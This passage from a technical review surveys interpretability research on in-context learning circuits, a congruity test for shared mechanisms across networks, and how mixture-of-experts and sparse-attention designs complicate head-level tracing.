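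*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the roles attention heads play in different models. It tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on sentences with arbitrary labels, such as *foo* for a pleasant evening and *bar* for a bad meal. All three models solved the task in much the same way. Middle-layer heads wrote each sentence's class into the residual stream at its label. At the last arrow in the prompt, "reader" heads attended to the labels whose stored class matched the new sentence and copied those labels. Other heads, which the paper calls brakes, made the most recent label a less likely answer.

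They counted a step as replicated if the same intervention changed the result in the same direction, with an interval that excluded zero, and a matched control had almost no effect. The effects could differ in size, and did so by up to a factor of three. The models also differed in how they implemented the steps:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with readers | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
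| Brake heads | Visible one at a time | Visible only as a group |
| From readers to output | Partly through later heads and MLPs | Mostly direct |
| Prompts without a repeated label that still get a label as the answer | 10% | 67% |

Testing one head at a time would have missed the brakes in Llama. Removing any single one of the 288 heads in its later layers changed the log-probability difference between the right and wrong labels by at most 0.12 nats. Removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised that difference by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

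One step replicated only in part. In Qwen, heads that detect repeated labels help switch the readers on. Removing these heads from the other two models changed the internal signal as predicted but did not change the answer. Gao and Gao think removing the heads also destroys other information they carry.

The brakes resemble the opposing heads that Wang found in three sizes of Pythia. Gao and Gao define brakes by their effect on the most recent label, though, while Wang's heads oppose the correct label. Testing both definitions in one model would show whether they select the same heads.

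Gao and Gao also found the same parts in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and report that the base model's heads still serve the same function after instruction tuning. But a smaller model may lack the mechanism: OLMo-2 1B never developed the readers or learned the task.

### Testing whether two networks share a mechanism

Gao and Gao could compare the models step by step because they had already worked out an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require a description of the algorithm. By their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all such models, so they generate a sample:

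1. Find each model's circuit for the task.
2. Make two variants of each model by changing components outside the circuit. These variants should still perform the task in the same way.
3. Check whether a variant of model 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of model 2, and count 1 if it is. The distance measures how badly a linear map converts one set of activations into the other, in both directions.
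4. Do the same for model 2, and repeat both checks n times.

If s is the total count, the score is

`congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|`

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the sibling is closer in 19 of them, s/n is 1.9 and the congruity is 0.1, which suggests different mechanisms. If the sibling is closer in 11, s/n is 1.1 and the congruity is 0.9, because the activations hardly distinguish a sibling from the other model.

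A score of 1 can also arise when model 1's variants are all nearly identical, while model 2's differ from one another more than they differ from model 1. The sibling then wins every comparison for model 1 and none for model 2, so s/n is 1. Reporting the two counts separately would show this problem.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a problem with known answers. They hand-coded six transformers to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four did this by sorting and two by counting, and each had 100 variants. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity also reflected partial similarity.

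They then used the *John and Mary* task, for which earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and another in Pythia models of several sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia 160M and 410M were each unexpectedly similar to one GPT-2 model.

Researchers hope to study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. These results only cover models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the first step still requires a circuit for the larger model. Models in one family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the task. The hand-coded programs avoid that problem, but testing this in language models would require two models from the same family known to use different algorithms.

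### The largest models tested

The main studies of each method demonstrated it on models of very different sizes:

| Method | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| **Task vectors and the heads behind them** | | |
| Overwriting the residual stream | Qwen 2 72B | Da Silva and colleagues |
| Function vectors | Qwen 2.5 72B | *Causality ≠ Invariance* |
| Separate language and meaning vectors | Gemma 3 12B | Lasnier and colleagues |
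| Interventions on single neurons | Gemma-2 9B | Ernst and colleagues |
| Task operators | Qwen3-8B | Xiong and colleagues |
| Function-vector against induction heads | Llama 2 7B | Yin and Steinhardt |
| **Tracing attention in an unmodified model** | | |
| Pairs of features | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | Kamath and colleagues |
| Many small replacement heads | Llama-3.1-8B | He and colleagues |
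| Directions in the query–key matrix | Gemma-2 2B | Franco and colleagues |
| **Retraining the model** | | |
| Sparse post-training | OLMo-7B | *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* |

The tenfold difference between task vectors and sparse post-training is probably due more to compute than to any known limit. Extracting a vector requires only ordinary runs of the model, not weeks of retraining.

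Results can also change with model size, as the overlap between function-vector and concept-vector heads did in Llama 3.1. No 2026 study seems to extract task vectors from a model larger than 72 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

### Experts, long reasoning and sparse attention for speed

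In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. No one seems to have published a task vector from such a model. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) constructs attention heads whose outputs are linearly independent for different task templates, which would give a router enough information to tell the tasks apart. This suggests that injecting a task vector could change both which experts process a token and the input they receive. Recording the router's choices with and without the vector would separate the two effects.

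*CoT Vectors* (2025) is the closest work on models that write out long chains of reasoning. For each question, it takes the activations at the answer tokens when the prompt includes the reasoning and subtracts the activations when it doesn't, then averages the differences over many questions. The average represents the effect of having the reasoning in the context. It doesn't show where a model stores the task while the model is still reasoning, and no task-vector study seems to have addressed that.

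Models with sparse attention for speed raise a different problem. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model with a small "indexer" that decides which earlier positions the main attention may read. *AttentionIndex* (2026) gives its score for reading position s from position t as

`I_ts = Σ_j w_tj · max(q_tj · k_s, 0)`

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, with queries `q_tj`, weights `w_tj` and one key `k_s` per position. The main attention reads only the highest-scoring positions, and *IndexCache* (2026) gives their number as 2,048. The indexer learns to imitate the layer's full attention, aggregated over the main attention heads.

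This kind of sparsity does little to help trace a circuit. In a 100,000-token text, the indexer removes about 98% of the edges at the last position, but each head there can still read from 2,048 positions, compared with an average of one or two in the sparse version of OLMo-7B. On any prompt shorter than 2,048 tokens, including the ten-token antonym prompt, the indexer removes no edges.

On longer prompts, patching could also change which positions the indexer selects. The output might then change because a position was added to or dropped from the selection, rather than because of what a head carries. Researchers could patch first with the selection held fixed, then again with the indexer allowed to change it.

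Compressed caches also make head-by-head tracing harder. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses an indexer in 21 of its 41 global attention layers, and the other 20 read a cache compressed by a factor of 128. An edge in those 20 layers leads to an entry that combines several tokens, so tracing would need another step to divide the credit among them.

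There seems to be no published study of task vectors or head attribution in DeepSeek-V3.2 or similar models. But head attribution already helps make some models faster. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) identifies the heads that retrieve distant information, keeps the full context for those, and lets the other heads discard distant tokens.

*Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) trained indexers for four Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters and kept the original weights frozen, so these models also allow a controlled test of the indexer's effect. Researchers could extract a task vector from the same long prompt in one of these models with the indexer on and with it off. Any difference between the two vectors would come from the selection of positions, because everything else in the model would be the same.
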